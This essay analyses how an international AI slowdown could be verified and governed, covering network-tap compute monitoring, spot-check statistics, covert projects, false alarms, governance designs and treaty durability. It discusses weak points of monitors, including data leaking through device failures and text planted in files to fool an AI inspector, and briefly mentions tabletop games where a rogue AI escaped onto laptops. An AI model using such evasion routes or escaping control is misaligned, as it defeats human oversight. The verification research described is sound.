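Once the chips are in declared buildings, inspectors need to know what the chips are computing without relying on the owner's word. Plan A's public research logs don't remove this problem, because someone still has to confirm that the logs match what the chips did.

The owners also have good reasons to keep inspectors away from the data. It includes customers' conversations, model weights worth billions of dollars and perhaps military work. The more a country shows in order to prove its compliance, the less secure it may feel. Harack and colleagues treat this as the central political difficulty for some agreements, and they estimate which kinds of agreement countries could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort:

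| Agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A slowdown depends mostly on the fourth row. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme to put simple verification devices in every data centre and send private records to a special data centre that both countries had checked. That centre could test the records against the rules and release only the result. They think such a system could be ready within a few years, but AI in weapons would remain extremely hard to inspect, because no military wants a rival to examine its drones.

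Another approach is to build the checks into the AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could report how much compute a training run used, or what data and methods went into it, without exposing the model. But new chips take years to design and deploy, and each country would have to trust chips that its rival might have tampered with.

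In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya considers it close to impossible to establish that an AI chip can be trusted. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon. This leaves the circuit layout intact and is nearly impossible to spot, even with an electron microscope. Cankaya would therefore treat every AI chip as untrustworthy and monitor the cables running in and out of the servers.

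### MIRI's system for existing hardware

Suppose an American data centre is running a chatbot and China wants to check that it isn't doing anything else. In Cankaya's system, engineers divide the servers into groups, perhaps of a few hundred chips each, and seal off each group except for a few monitored cables. A device called a network tap copies all the data that passes through these cables.

The tap sends China only a hash of the copy, which is a short fingerprint that anyone with the data can calculate but that can't be turned back into the data. If the Americans later changed a single character in their records, the fingerprint would no longer match. The Americans keep the original data and can check every fingerprint on its way out to make sure the tap isn't leaking anything else.

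Later, China picks some fingerprints at random. The Americans have to supply the matching data, but only to a small, isolated set of computers inside their own building. At least three separate clusters check the data, one trusted by each country and one by a third party. They recalculate the fingerprints, rerun the computation and compare the results. They also check whether the model was on the approved list and whether the chips were running it or training something.

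The clusters' results must match before any result leaves the room. If the sample passes, China learns only that it passed. If the Americans can't produce the data, they fail the check. If they produce the data but the rerun doesn't match the record, the two sides have to investigate, because the cause could be a false record or a fault.

Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* recommends making the taps so simple that both sides can physically inspect them. All the complicated software would run on the checking computers, which are much easier to guard because they might fill only three racks.

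Random checks work well here because a country that wants to cheat secretly has to succeed every time, while the inspectors need to catch it only once. If a fraction *p* of the records are false and inspectors check *n* of them, then the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 300 checks, inspectors have a 95% chance of noticing if 1% of the records are false. If only 0.1% are false, the chance falls to 26%, and they need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%. The number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the data centre, so large sites take relatively little work to inspect.

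A small percentage of a large site can still be a lot of compute, though. In a data centre with a million H100s, 0.1% is 1,000 chips, which could reach the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about 12 days. The false records from those 12 days would make up about 0.04% of the month's total, and inspectors would need roughly 7,500 checks that month for a 95% chance of catching one. That seems feasible if computers do the checking. The estimate assumes that every check on a false record exposes it and that all traffic goes through the taps.

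To support the second assumption, guards and sensors would watch for data leaving by other routes. Cankaya also suggests occasionally filling the memory of a group of servers with random data and checking that all of it is there, which would leave no room for a hidden program. This would take tens of minutes, or hours if it included the servers' storage drives.

### How much is ready, and what it would cost

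Nobody has built this system or had a skilled team try to defeat it. Stock exchanges and armed forces already use network taps, one of its parts, and most of the others exist in some form. But one necessary component, a device that strips hidden messages out of network traffic, exists only on a programmable switch, and a treaty would probably need it in fixed hardware that is harder to tamper with. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and asks readers to find its mistakes.

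Training is harder to monitor than ordinary use. A model serving customers can run on a few hundred chips that work more or less on their own, with little data entering or leaving the group. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data. Inspectors would need to draw one boundary around the whole cluster or tap much faster cables, and engineers are still finding out whether they can tap those cables cheaply.

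Rerunning a computation exactly is also tricky, because AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Cankaya has reproduced the output of a small Chinese model, Qwen3 4B, by tracking details such as the software version and how many requests the chips handled at once. The method still needs to be much more efficient.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data, may eventually remove the need for the isolated computers. However, they are slow to produce. In one experiment that Cankaya cites, a single chip took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens (pieces of text) correctly. At that rate, 1,000 checks would take one chip a little over nine days, or ten chips less than a day. That is fast enough to be useful for spot checks on small models, but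 frontier models are much larger.

Cost doesn't look like the main obstacle. Kokotajlo estimates in 80,000 Hours that the first verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Cankaya's design goal is to keep the cost below 10% of the cost of the hardware being monitored, and ideally below 1%. Even 10% would be modest compared with the harm of a catastrophe, though companies would certainly object.

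How long all this would take is less clear. Cankaya wants a system that engineers could install in weeks or months, once developed. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project's monitoring technology would take one to two years to develop, while Harack and colleagues allow up to five years in the Oxford report. The estimates differ partly because the Oxford report's system would have to handle even very secret government work. But if a deal had to start in 2029, a system ready five years from now would be too late.

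### What a covert project could achieve

Inspections of declared data centres don't rule out secret AI development by a country that has signed the agreement. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

A simple illustration shows what this estimate depends on. It is not the project's own model. Suppose that someone with all the world's compute would need one year to get from today's AI to superintelligence. The time a covert project needs then depends on how strongly research speed depends on compute:

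| How research speed grows with compute | Time with 1.5% of the compute | Time with 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 67 years | 1,000 years |
| Five times faster for each tenfold increase | 19 years | 125 years |
| With the square root | 8 years | 32 years |
| With the 0.3 power | 3.5 years | 8 years |

The second row uses the AI Futures Project's rule of thumb, which Davidson applied to the overhang, and is consistent with "more than a decade". But nobody has measured this relationship well, and if the bottom row is right, a ten-year slowdown would be harder to sustain.

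The 1.5% is also uncertain. A reader of *Additional Research for Plan A*, a team member's post listing open questions, quotes the project's estimate that China could end up with between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant compute without giving clear evidence of a violation. The project puts an 80% probability on that range, assuming China began preparing a year before the deal and the United States enforced the rules competently. Under those conditions, 1.5% is slightly pessimistic, but longer preparation or sloppier enforcement could produce a higher figure.

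A member of the Plan A team, replying to readers of thezvi, estimated around a 10% chance that a covert project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. The project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal. It would also have trouble using the legal AIs for its research, because inspectors would monitor their use. The team member also gave the deal about a 50% chance of dissolving or badly weakening by then, so the team considers an open breakdown much more likely than successful cheating.

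Readers have challenged these estimates in several ways. One noted that the project's median guess for a covert programme's compute is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. By the reader's estimate, running a human brain takes about a thousand trillion operations per second, roughly what one H100 can do. The covert programme would therefore have enough compute to run at least 1.5 million brains, if it knew how to write the software. *Additional Research for Plan A* answered that this is a reason to hold back algorithms and let compute grow, because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects. The reader then asked what would stop the covert project from rediscovering the forbidden algorithms.

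Nothing would stop a covert team from trying, but the breakthroughs it would need have been rare so far. According to a reply on thezvi's post, people have also been thinking about brain-like designs for a long time without success. A covert team is therefore unlikely to find a breakthrough quickly, though this inference rests on a short history.

Another reader asked how the model squares with the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, in which a fictional company uses 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP to create its most dangerous AI. At the reader's figure of 30% utilisation, 1.5 million H100s would perform that much computation in just under three years, so the final training run alone wouldn't take a decade. A covert project would spend the rest of the time working out what to train, which the company in *AI 2027* had an earlier superhuman AI to do. How long the project would need therefore depends mostly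 on how much it could learn from everyone else.

Whether compliance could be verified also depends on when the slowdown begins. *Additional Research for Plan A* argues that the prospects look very good if it begins a year before AI can automate coding, and even better if it begins much earlier. Covert projects become far more worrying if it begins in the middle of an intelligence explosion. If the full stock of compute needed only one more month instead of a year, every time in the table would shrink by a factor of 12, so 19 years would become about 19 months and 3.5 years would become 3.5 months.

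### Why a fast takeoff doesn't favour racing

That last calculation makes a slowdown look fragile, but it also supports Kokotajlo's point that anyone alarmed by a small hidden cluster should be more alarmed by today's giant data centres. Suppose a covert project with 1.5% of the world's compute could reach superintelligence in two years. A project with all of it would need 11 days if speed grows in proportion to compute, three months if it grows with the square root of compute, or seven months if it grows with compute to the power of 0.3. In a race, the leading companies have a large share of that compute, and nobody has agreed to stop them.

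This argument is a good reply to someone who opposes a deal because people might cheat. It shows only that having no deal is more dangerous in the same circumstances, not that the deal would be safe. It also doesn't establish how much time the deal would gain. If compute matters a lot, removing 98.5% of it delays superintelligence by decades, but if it matters as little as in the 0.3 case, the delay in the example above is only 17 months.

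Two commenters in the AI Futures Project thread also disagreed about whether anyone would attempt a covert project. The first expected that governments frightened enough to sign such a deal would be too frightened to break it. The second replied that fear would lead them to agree on a lower limit for everyone, but each would still gain an advantage by secretly going a little above it. The first thought that countries sometimes keep their promises anyway. This is true, but a verification system should work even when one of the countries is dishonest.

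Countries would have to rely on their own spies and satellites to look for undeclared sites. The think tank IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without another country's cooperation. Harack and colleagues think such methods can reveal roughly what a rival is doing, such as how much it invests in chips and power, but not what the chips are computing. The United Nations brief includes whistleblower protection among its verification methods because people who work on a project know much more than a satellite can show.

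### False alarms

A monitoring system can also do harm by flagging a country that hasn't cheated. A computer error can cause this, and Cankaya gives the example of a cosmic ray that flips a single bit and makes a fingerprint fail to match. Checking software might also flag an unusual but legal request.

Cankaya expects inspectors' computers to screen millions of workloads a day, so even a very low error rate would cause trouble. At three million checks a day, one mistaken alarm per million would mean about 1,100 false alarms a year. If the inspectors treated each one as a violation, the deal would soon collapse. But if they got used to dismissing alarms, a country that cheated could call the evidence a malfunction. Cankaya cites the mistaken American claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous evidence.

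The two sides would therefore need to test the equipment together before relying on it, to learn what ordinary faults look like and how often they happen. They would also have to agree in advance how to respond to an alarm. For example, they might rerun the check, then have the owner disclose a bit more data, and then send inspectors to the machine. Cankaya wants this process always to end with a finding of either technical error or malice, but doesn't say how to guarantee that. Reaching a finding will probably be hard in some cases, because the evidence needed might be what the owner most wants to keep secret.

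There should also be a limit on how many faults each side's equipment may cause. A device could be designed to leak information through its failures, one yes-or-no answer at a time. Two or three failures would reveal almost nothing, but thousands might reveal something significant.

### Research that inspectors can't check

Some rules are much easier to check than others. A computer can tell whether a model is on an approved list, but it takes judgement to decide whether a new model should be on the list, or whether a conversation shows someone using a legal model for forbidden research.

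AI might help with such judgements. Cankaya describes an experimental inspector that Hausenloy and Li built from Claude. It judges from a computer's power use, memory and temperature whether the machine is training a model or running one. Another system has a language model read private files and report only true, false, unsure or error. Such inspectors could read far more than people, without revealing the contents. But someone might plant text in the files that tricks the inspector into approving them, and each country would want to know who had trained it.

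Total compute is easier to measure, but Cankaya doesn't think measuring it is enough. A cap on FLOP can be a good rule for a halt, but measuring compute won't show whether a company is moving to neuralese or using a legal model in a forbidden way. Plan A requires checking things like these, so it needs more verification than a simple limit on training, although it would also give outsiders far more to read.

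Kokotajlo points out in 80,000 Hours that a company could do a lot between visits if auditors came only once a month. Publishing logs in real time would avoid this problem, but only for work that is logged.

Much AI research would be hard to detect, because someone can work out an important idea on paper and test it on a few chips that no treaty covers. An inspector could ask researchers what they are working on, but they might lie, and even honest researchers would find it hard to prove that they are not doing something. This problem limits both MIRI's proposed ban on dangerous research and Plan A's attempt to slow algorithmic progress. Governments could probably stop large teams from working openly on forbidden methods, which would slow the work down a lot, but they couldn't verify that nobody was thinking about those methods.

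### What nuclear inspection can teach

Arms control offers some encouragement. In the 1980s, new ways to verify missiles made more deals politically possible, and Harack and colleagues credit these methods with helping to enable the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. This is a good reason to develop verification equipment before leaders ask for it.

Nuclear researchers have also worked on checking things they aren't allowed to see. A system called CIVET takes radiation measurements from a warhead and shows the inspector only whether it passes, which keeps the design secret. Cankaya's isolated computers use the same idea. But CIVET runs fairly simple software on simple hardware, while an inspector checking AI work has to rerun some of the most complicated computations there are. After three decades, nuclear researchers still haven't built electronics that both rivals can trust,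 apart from extremely basic chips. This is why Cankaya has each country bring its own computers and compares their answers.

Chips differ from warheads in other ways. Inspectors can count warheads and return a year later, because a warhead's purpose doesn't change. They would have to monitor chips continuously, because the same chip can run a chatbot in the morning and train a banned model in the afternoon. There are also millions of chips, and they have many civilian uses.

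Failing to find a few hidden chips matters less than failing to find a few hidden warheads. A country that hides 1.5% of a large nuclear arsenal can still destroy several cities, while 1.5% of the world's AI chips might do only a small part of the research needed for superintelligence. But hidden chips, unlike warheads, become more powerful when someone else publishes a better method that the people running them can copy.

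## Who would set and administer the rules

Even if inspectors can determine exactly what a company is doing with its chips, somebody has to decide whether to let it continue. Under a slowdown, governments would face this decision whenever someone found a promising new training method, and they would often disagree.

Plan A leaves the decision to national regulators, who bargain with each other. MIRI's draft gives it to a council on which the United States and China each have a veto. Other people would merge all frontier development into one international project, whose managers would decide. In outline, the three designs compare as follows:

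| | Plan A | MIRI's draft | Exclusive joint project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets limits | National regulators, after bargaining between governments | A technical body, under the council | The project's board |
| Who inspects | American and Chinese inspectors, perhaps neutral ones; anyone can read the research | The technical body, plus separate American and Chinese efforts | Members' own staff inside the project; inspectors everywhere else |
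| Who votes | Nobody formally | The United States and China | Member states, equally or by contribution |
| Who can veto | Nobody formally, but each government controls its own companies | The United States or China | Depends on the charter |
| Who can raise the ceiling | The United States and China together | The technical body, unless either country objects | The board |
| How outsiders join | By negotiation, mostly in the first year or two | By accepting the terms, without a vote | By contributing money, chips or researchers |
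| A disputed method, until governments agree | Presumably legal where the home government allows it | Off-limits for larger training runs | Up to the managers |

The last row probably matters most, as the dispute over continual learning in Plan A's scenario shows. Chinese regulators think their company's new method is fine, but American regulators want a ban. Both have a case, because AIs that learn on the job would be worth a lot of money but harder to test before release.

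### National regulators and the Consortium

In Plan A, the participating countries form "the Consortium", a group of governments that see each other's research and negotiate about it. The Consortium has power over companies only through the companies' own governments. People sometimes mistake Plan A for a proposal to set up a world AI regulator, because the scenario refers to the countries by this single name and describes the Consortium steering research and pausing AI progress.

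One reason for this design is that company secrecy would limit a central regulator. If its staff saw the companies' secrets, they couldn't fully explain their decisions, and everyone else would have to trust them. Without that access, they could enforce only crude rules, such as a cap on compute. When companies publish their research, every national regulator can read the same material and see what the others have permitted.

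Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the arrangement would be more like the American alliance with the Soviet Union in the Second World War than a treaty that leaders sign before going home. The two countries didn't trust each other, and the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project, but their staffs were constantly in touch about who would do what. He imagines hundreds of officials in Washington and Beijing working on AI in the same way. The alliance is a good example of rivals cooperating without trust, but a weaker one of rivals settling their differences, since the two countries had a common enemy and fell out soon after defeating it.

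The United States and China would consult other countries from the start and bring in most of the major ones over a year or two. They would need every country with a large AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain, and would add more as other companies caught up. Members wouldn't all be equally involved, and Kokotajlo admits that he and his co-authors "handwave" over how much power each would have. A country that stayed out could still read the published research, so access to chips would probably have to be the main reason to join.

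In the continual-learning case, companies and nonprofits worldwide quickly notice the Chinese result. Experts argue about it in public, and regulators in every country can read the debate, including the complaints of rival companies. Neither of the other designs would bring as much expertise to the question.

It is much less clear how the argument would end. In the scenario, the Chinese and American presidents settle it by bargaining and threats. A critic of the AI Futures Project quotes the scenario's general rule that governments ban the practices most countries think unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". This describes how such arguments might turn out, but it includes no formal vote or deadline. If the presidents couldn't agree, the method would presumably stay legal in China.

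Delay therefore helps whoever wants to use the method. While the governments talk, other companies can copy it, and so can a covert project.

The critic doubts that the procedure was left out by accident, because any procedure that suited the United States would tend not to suit China. If only those two vote, nobody can break a tie, but if other countries also vote, one of the two has to accept that it may lose. In the AI Futures Project discussion, the critic adds that China would object to letting other countries vote, and so doubts that democracies other than the United States would get much say.

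This is a good objection to majority voting, though governments could agree on other things, such as deadlines or what happens to a method while they argue. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* raises a problem that better procedures wouldn't solve. Seeing each other's research doesn't help countries reach a bargain if one of them finds the division of benefits unacceptable. China's leaders might fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI they control to better AI they share with a consortium.

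### MIRI's council and technical body

Scher and colleagues give their coalition two governing bodies. The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China. It sets policy, adopts the budget, approves surprise inspections and appoints a Director-General. The Director-General runs the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates chip tracking, checks how owners use their chips, and classifies research as permitted, monitored or banned.

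The Council can act only if all its members agree, and any member can overrule the technical body. Scher and colleagues want few members at first because the rules will have to change quickly, and every extra member is another government that can refuse. If each member independently had a 90% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all would accept it would be 81% with two members, 59% with five, and 21% with 15. Real governments influence each other, so the chance of agreement wouldn't fall quite this fast, but a large council with vetoes would get very little done.

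The Chinese company's work would probably be illegal from the start, since this draft restricts methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable. But the company might discover the method by accident in a training run small enough to need no approval. Each country would have an agency with a secure system for reporting and containing such discoveries, and the technical body would receive the reports.

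If China insisted that the method was harmless, the United States could raise a formal concern. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to give an explanation. If the explanation didn't satisfy the United States, it could take the matter to the Council, which could ask the technical body to hold a closed session and make a recommendation.

If inaction posed a security risk, the Director-General could immediately redraw the boundaries of restricted research to cover the new method, or lower the limits on training. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Acting this way would be much faster than arranging a call between presidents, and it would give the experts time to run tests.

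After 30 days, China could refuse to extend the order. But training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and the United States could veto adding the method to that list. A US inspector at the site could also refuse to approve the run. A deadlock might leave Chinese researchers free to study the method on small clusters but unable to use it in larger training runs.

This rule seems about right for a dangerous method, but it would also let the United States block a harmless method because it made Chinese companies more competitive, and China could do the same in return. Neither country could appeal to anyone else. They might end up trading approvals, much as in the bargaining in Plan A, except that nobody could use the methods in the meantime.

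Scrutiny would also be narrower than in Plan A. The technical body's staff could examine the code and data and test the trained models, but other governments might get only a summary of the results. The Director-General could tell the public more if this seemed necessary to reduce the risk of extinction. Outside scientists would mostly have to trust the technical body's findings.

### Where the Council could get stuck

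The Council could deadlock over the choice of Director-General and the budget, as well as over new methods. The Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once, and the United States and China have to agree on whom to appoint. If the job fell vacant during a dispute between them, it's unclear who would hold the emergency powers. The two countries also have to agree on the budget, so either could cut off the technical body's funding by refusing to approve one. But neither could dismiss a Director-General alone, which would give the Director-General some independence.

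Surprise inspections look like a more serious weakness. Scher and colleagues model them on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote within 12 hours to stop it. MIRI's draft instead requires the whole Council to agree before an inspection can go ahead. The United States or China could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, even though they are the two countries most likely to have a covert project worth finding.

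Even after the Council approved an inspection, the host would have 24 hours to open the site and could reject individual inspectors. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the Council changed the limit.

The draft partly makes up for this by having the United States and China each run their own verification effort through their intelligence agencies. The technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned, unfiltered. That would help them spot suspicious activity, but it wouldn't get inspectors into a building the other country wanted to keep shut. Adopting the convention's rule would solve that problem. While the Council had only two members, the country requesting an inspection could always prevent a three-quarters vote against it, so every request would go ahead, up to the annual limit. Given the stakes, that may be the better arrangement,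 though both governments would probably dislike it.

### What other countries would get

Countries outside the Council would have little formal power. The Council could invite them to its debates and show them secret information, but they couldn't vote, and the Council could amend the agreement without their consent. If the company in the example were French, France would have to enforce a ban that the United States and China had agreed on between themselves.

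Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join anyway, once they understand the danger. Their plan also gives countries practical reasons to join. Members could normally buy AI chips from each other and, if they accepted monitoring, keep running AI. The technical body would normally refuse chip sales to outsiders. Countries that still refused to join might face sanctions.

The rules for chip-making equipment would be stricter. The Council would have to approve every transfer unanimously, even between members, because a country might join, build factories and then leave. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, but a factory can keep making them for much longer.

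All this depends on a few countries that wouldn't be on the Council at first. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, which makes the lithography machines. Scher and colleagues expect that some countries with this kind of leverage will get a seat, but leave the details to the negotiators. Each new seat would make the agreement more acceptable to other countries but would also add another veto.

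Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, needs a separate arrangement because of its disputed status. It isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. It admits International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for an AI agreement. This looks legally workable, though China would have to accept it.

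### One project with exclusive rights

Instead of regulating competing companies, governments could also have a single global project build frontier AI for everyone. Scher and colleagues cite two such proposals, by Hausenloy and colleagues (2023) and by Miles Brundage (2024). The 2023 proposal would create a Multinational AGI Consortium, the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other development of advanced AI, but not narrow AI. This is nearly the opposite of Plan A's Consortium, which is supposed to keep many companies at the frontier.

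Brundage's version is a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory. CERN shows that countries can share the cost of research that few would pay for alone. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, however much it contributes. But any country may build its own particle accelerator, and CERN leads mainly because so few want to pay for one. Many companies already want to pay for frontier AI, so an AI project would need a legal monopoly as well as a shared budget.

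Intelsat is a closer precedent for the monopoly. Governments created it in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites, and its members later agreed not to set up rival systems that would do it significant economic harm. Votes depended on investment, and the United States began with about 61% of the vote. The early rules kept it from making major decisions alone by requiring support at least 12.5 percentage points above the largest member's share.

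Intelsat's exclusivity didn't last. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded a competing organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. In 1984 the American government decided to permit private competitors. Competition of either kind would be a disaster for an AI project meant to prevent a race, though it wasn't one for satellite communications.

Intelsat's voting rules would also be hard to transfer to AI. Suppose votes depended on how much compute each country contributed, and the United States had 60%, China 20% and everyone else 20%. Under the early Intelsat rule, the United States would need another 12.5 percentage points to pass a decision. It could get these from its allies and outvote China every time. China would presumably insist on a veto, and the board would then work much like MIRI's Council.

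Other proposed joint projects wouldn't have exclusive rights. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), published at Oxford, proposes that mid-sized economies pool their computing power and build frontier models together. It says their existing, planned and "within-reach" capacity is likely to be enough in the next few years, though keeping up with the frontier would probably take significantly more investment. The project's summary, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, mentions CERN and Airbus as precedents. Airbus seems the better comparison, since the joint effort would add another competitor. It could still affect a slowdown, because the United States and China would find it hard to deny a vote to countries with their own frontier models.

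Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an American-led partnership between allied governments and companies, alongside a separate agreement on advanced chips and an international agency. The agency would begin by evaluating frontier models and work up to trial inspections of data centres. This arrangement keeps the inspectors apart from the people building the AI, but an American-led alliance wouldn't by itself give China a reason to stop its own development.

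### The disputed method inside a joint project

If one project had exclusive rights, the Chinese company couldn't legally develop continual learning for frontier models. It might still discover the method while working on a narrower system. It would then presumably have to pass it to the project, where American and Chinese scientists could test it together on the world's most advanced model. These scientists would know more about that model than any outside regulator could. The project's director could also halt the tests immediately, without asking either government.

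However, the people judging the method would be the same people who wanted to use it, and no rival company would be checking their work for mistakes. If the project kept its research secret, it would have much of the expertise but little of the outside criticism that Plan A relies on.

The scientists might also split along national lines and refer the question to the board. If the charter called for a majority vote, the board could settle the matter quickly, but the losing country might leave, and its researchers would take home what they knew about the method. If the charter gave each major country a veto, it would also have to specify whether work stops or continues during a disagreement.

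Governments would probably find an exclusive project the hardest design to accept. Plan A would let OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek keep competing with each other, and MIRI's draft would at least let them keep selling their existing models. An exclusive project would take over their frontier business, and its members would have to agree on where to put the data centres, who should run them and who could use the results.

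A joint project wouldn't remove the need for inspections either. According to the Oxford study of verification, an agreement to pool AI resources could be checked with today's methods, but an exclusive project would also need inspectors to check that nobody was developing frontier AI elsewhere. Somebody would have to define "frontier", too. A Chinese company could argue that continual learning for factory robots was narrow AI and outside the project's authority, which would revive the original dispute in a slightly different form.

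Starting such a project therefore seems more realistic after a halt than during a race. Companies that could no longer train frontier models on their own would have less to lose by joining. Scher and colleagues suggest this order when they list a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions they propose.

### Borrowing a temporary stop

Plan A could adopt part of MIRI's procedure without creating a global regulator. For example, any major government could have the right to suspend use of a new method worldwide for 30 days while experts in several countries tested it and published the results. National regulators would still make the final decision. Kokotajlo has said he would gladly accept a better structure than the one in the scenario, so this rule wouldn't conflict with the plan's aims.

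Governments would be tempted to use the right against each other's companies. A limit on suspensions, like the draft's limit on surprise inspections, would discourage this. But a government might then run out of suspensions in a year with many dangerous discoveries. A government that suspended a method would also still have to persuade the others within 30 days. And because Plan A publishes research as it happens, a covert project could start using the suspended method on the first day.

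## How long a deal would last, and what happens if it breaks down

All of these institutions would stop working if the United States or China walked out. When 80,000 Hours asked Kokotajlo why he prefers Plan A to Plan S, he agreed that the main reason is that he expects governments to give up on a shutdown eventually, after which AI companies would race again at full speed. Supporters of a shutdown would probably call him too pessimistic about international cooperation, and he accepts that they may be right.

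The Plan A team estimates a 50% chance that a deal would end or badly weaken within ten years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by a member of the team, argues that this makes a shutdown the worse plan, because it would produce less alignment research in the same time. The paper considers a covert project overtaking the deal slightly worse than a breakdown, but only about 20% likely.

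### How a yearly risk adds up

As an illustration, suppose that a deal has the same chance *p* of collapsing every year. The chance that it lasts *n* years is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 25 years | Lasts 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 60% | 45% |
| 5% | 60% | 28% | 13% |
| 6.7% (equivalent to the team's 50% over ten years) | 50% | 18% | 6% |
| 10% | 35% | 7% | 1% |

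Plan A needs about ten years. Some supporters of a halt want to use the time to make people smarter, which would take about 40. With a 5% risk of breaking down each year, a ten-year slowdown has about a 60% chance of finishing. A 40-year halt would need a yearly risk of about 1.3% to have the same chance.

This comparison is a bit unfair to a halt, because it counts only deals that run their full course. A halt that collapsed after 15 years would still have given everyone 15 more years. If governments had also held down chip production, there would be no compute overhang to speed up the race afterwards, whereas Plan A would leave one.

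The yearly risk probably isn't the same for both plans, either. The AI Futures Project expects a halt to be less stable than Plan A, and the citizens' dividend would help keep Plan A popular. But as Davidson argues in Forethought, every project able to start an intelligence explosion under Plan A would have to worry that another might go first. Asking companies to give up less therefore doesn't guarantee that Plan A would be more stable.

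### What the record of arms control suggests

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander bases his expectations for a deal on nuclear agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START in 1991. That treaty and its successor, New START, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons for most of three decades. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

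The Iran nuclear deal, under which Iran limited uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief, did much worse. It took effect in January 2016, and President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Good verification wasn't enough to keep the United States in the deal.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970, and nearly every country belongs to it. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, but the other members stayed. Most of them had promised not to build weapons they didn't have. Under an AI deal, the two leading countries would have to hold back their most valuable technology, so the deal would be more like START.

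These cases allow a very rough estimate of the yearly risk. START and New START (up to the suspension), the Iran deal and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the United States left in 2019, were in force for a combined 60 years or so. Counting START and New START as one arrangement, all three ended, which is one collapse every 20 years, or 5% a year. Adding the NPT's 56 years lowers the figure to about 2.6%. Four famous agreements are a tiny sample, and choosing four others could easily give a different answer. The team's 6.7% also includes deals that weaken without ending, so it should be somewhat higher than these figures.

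*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) looked at a much larger set of 128 agreements. Nearly 40% have no oversight at all. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues conclude that such agreements need rivals who feel very vulnerable and trust each other at the same time. They classified the agreements by type of oversight, so their results don't give a yearly risk of collapse. But the results suggest that an AI deal would be hard to replace if it collapsed. START took nine years to negotiate, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and companies that had resumed racing might need far less time to build superintelligence.

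A deal also seems less likely to last when countries have to give up more. The think tank CNAS (2022) found that the ban on permanently blinding lasers has worked very well, while attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities failed. An army loses little by doing without blinding lasers, but a navy that stops attacking merchant ships may lose a war. Superintelligence looks much more like submarine warfare, because countries would be giving up a large advantage.

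The AI Futures Project knows this evidence is thin. In *Plan A*, it lists a more serious look at how often past agreements declined among its suggestions for further work, and adds that Plan A would be a much bigger deal than any of them.

### Why the risk might fall or rise

The yearly risk would change over time, although assuming it is constant simplifies the arithmetic. One member of the Plan A team puts the chance of collapse or serious weakening at 35–40% within the first five years. Combined with a 50% chance over ten years, this implies a risk of about 9% a year for the first five years and about 4% a year for the next five.

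There are good reasons to expect the yearly risk of breakdown to fall. Inspectors would learn which alarms to ignore, and officials would get used to working together. Lasting a few years would also be evidence that the deal was sturdy. Suppose the yearly risk is either 2% or 20%, and both seem equally likely at the start. The average risk in the first year is then 11%. If the deal is still in force after ten years, the chance that its yearly risk is 2% has risen to 88%, and the expected risk for the next year is about 4%.

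A frightening enemy could also keep the countries together. In about four of the AI Futures Project's roughly 100 tabletop games, governments shut down most data centres because a rogue AI had escaped and was moving between people's laptops. Kokotajlo compares the coalition's mood in those games to that of the Second World War. The games ran out of time before anyone could see whether the coalition would last.

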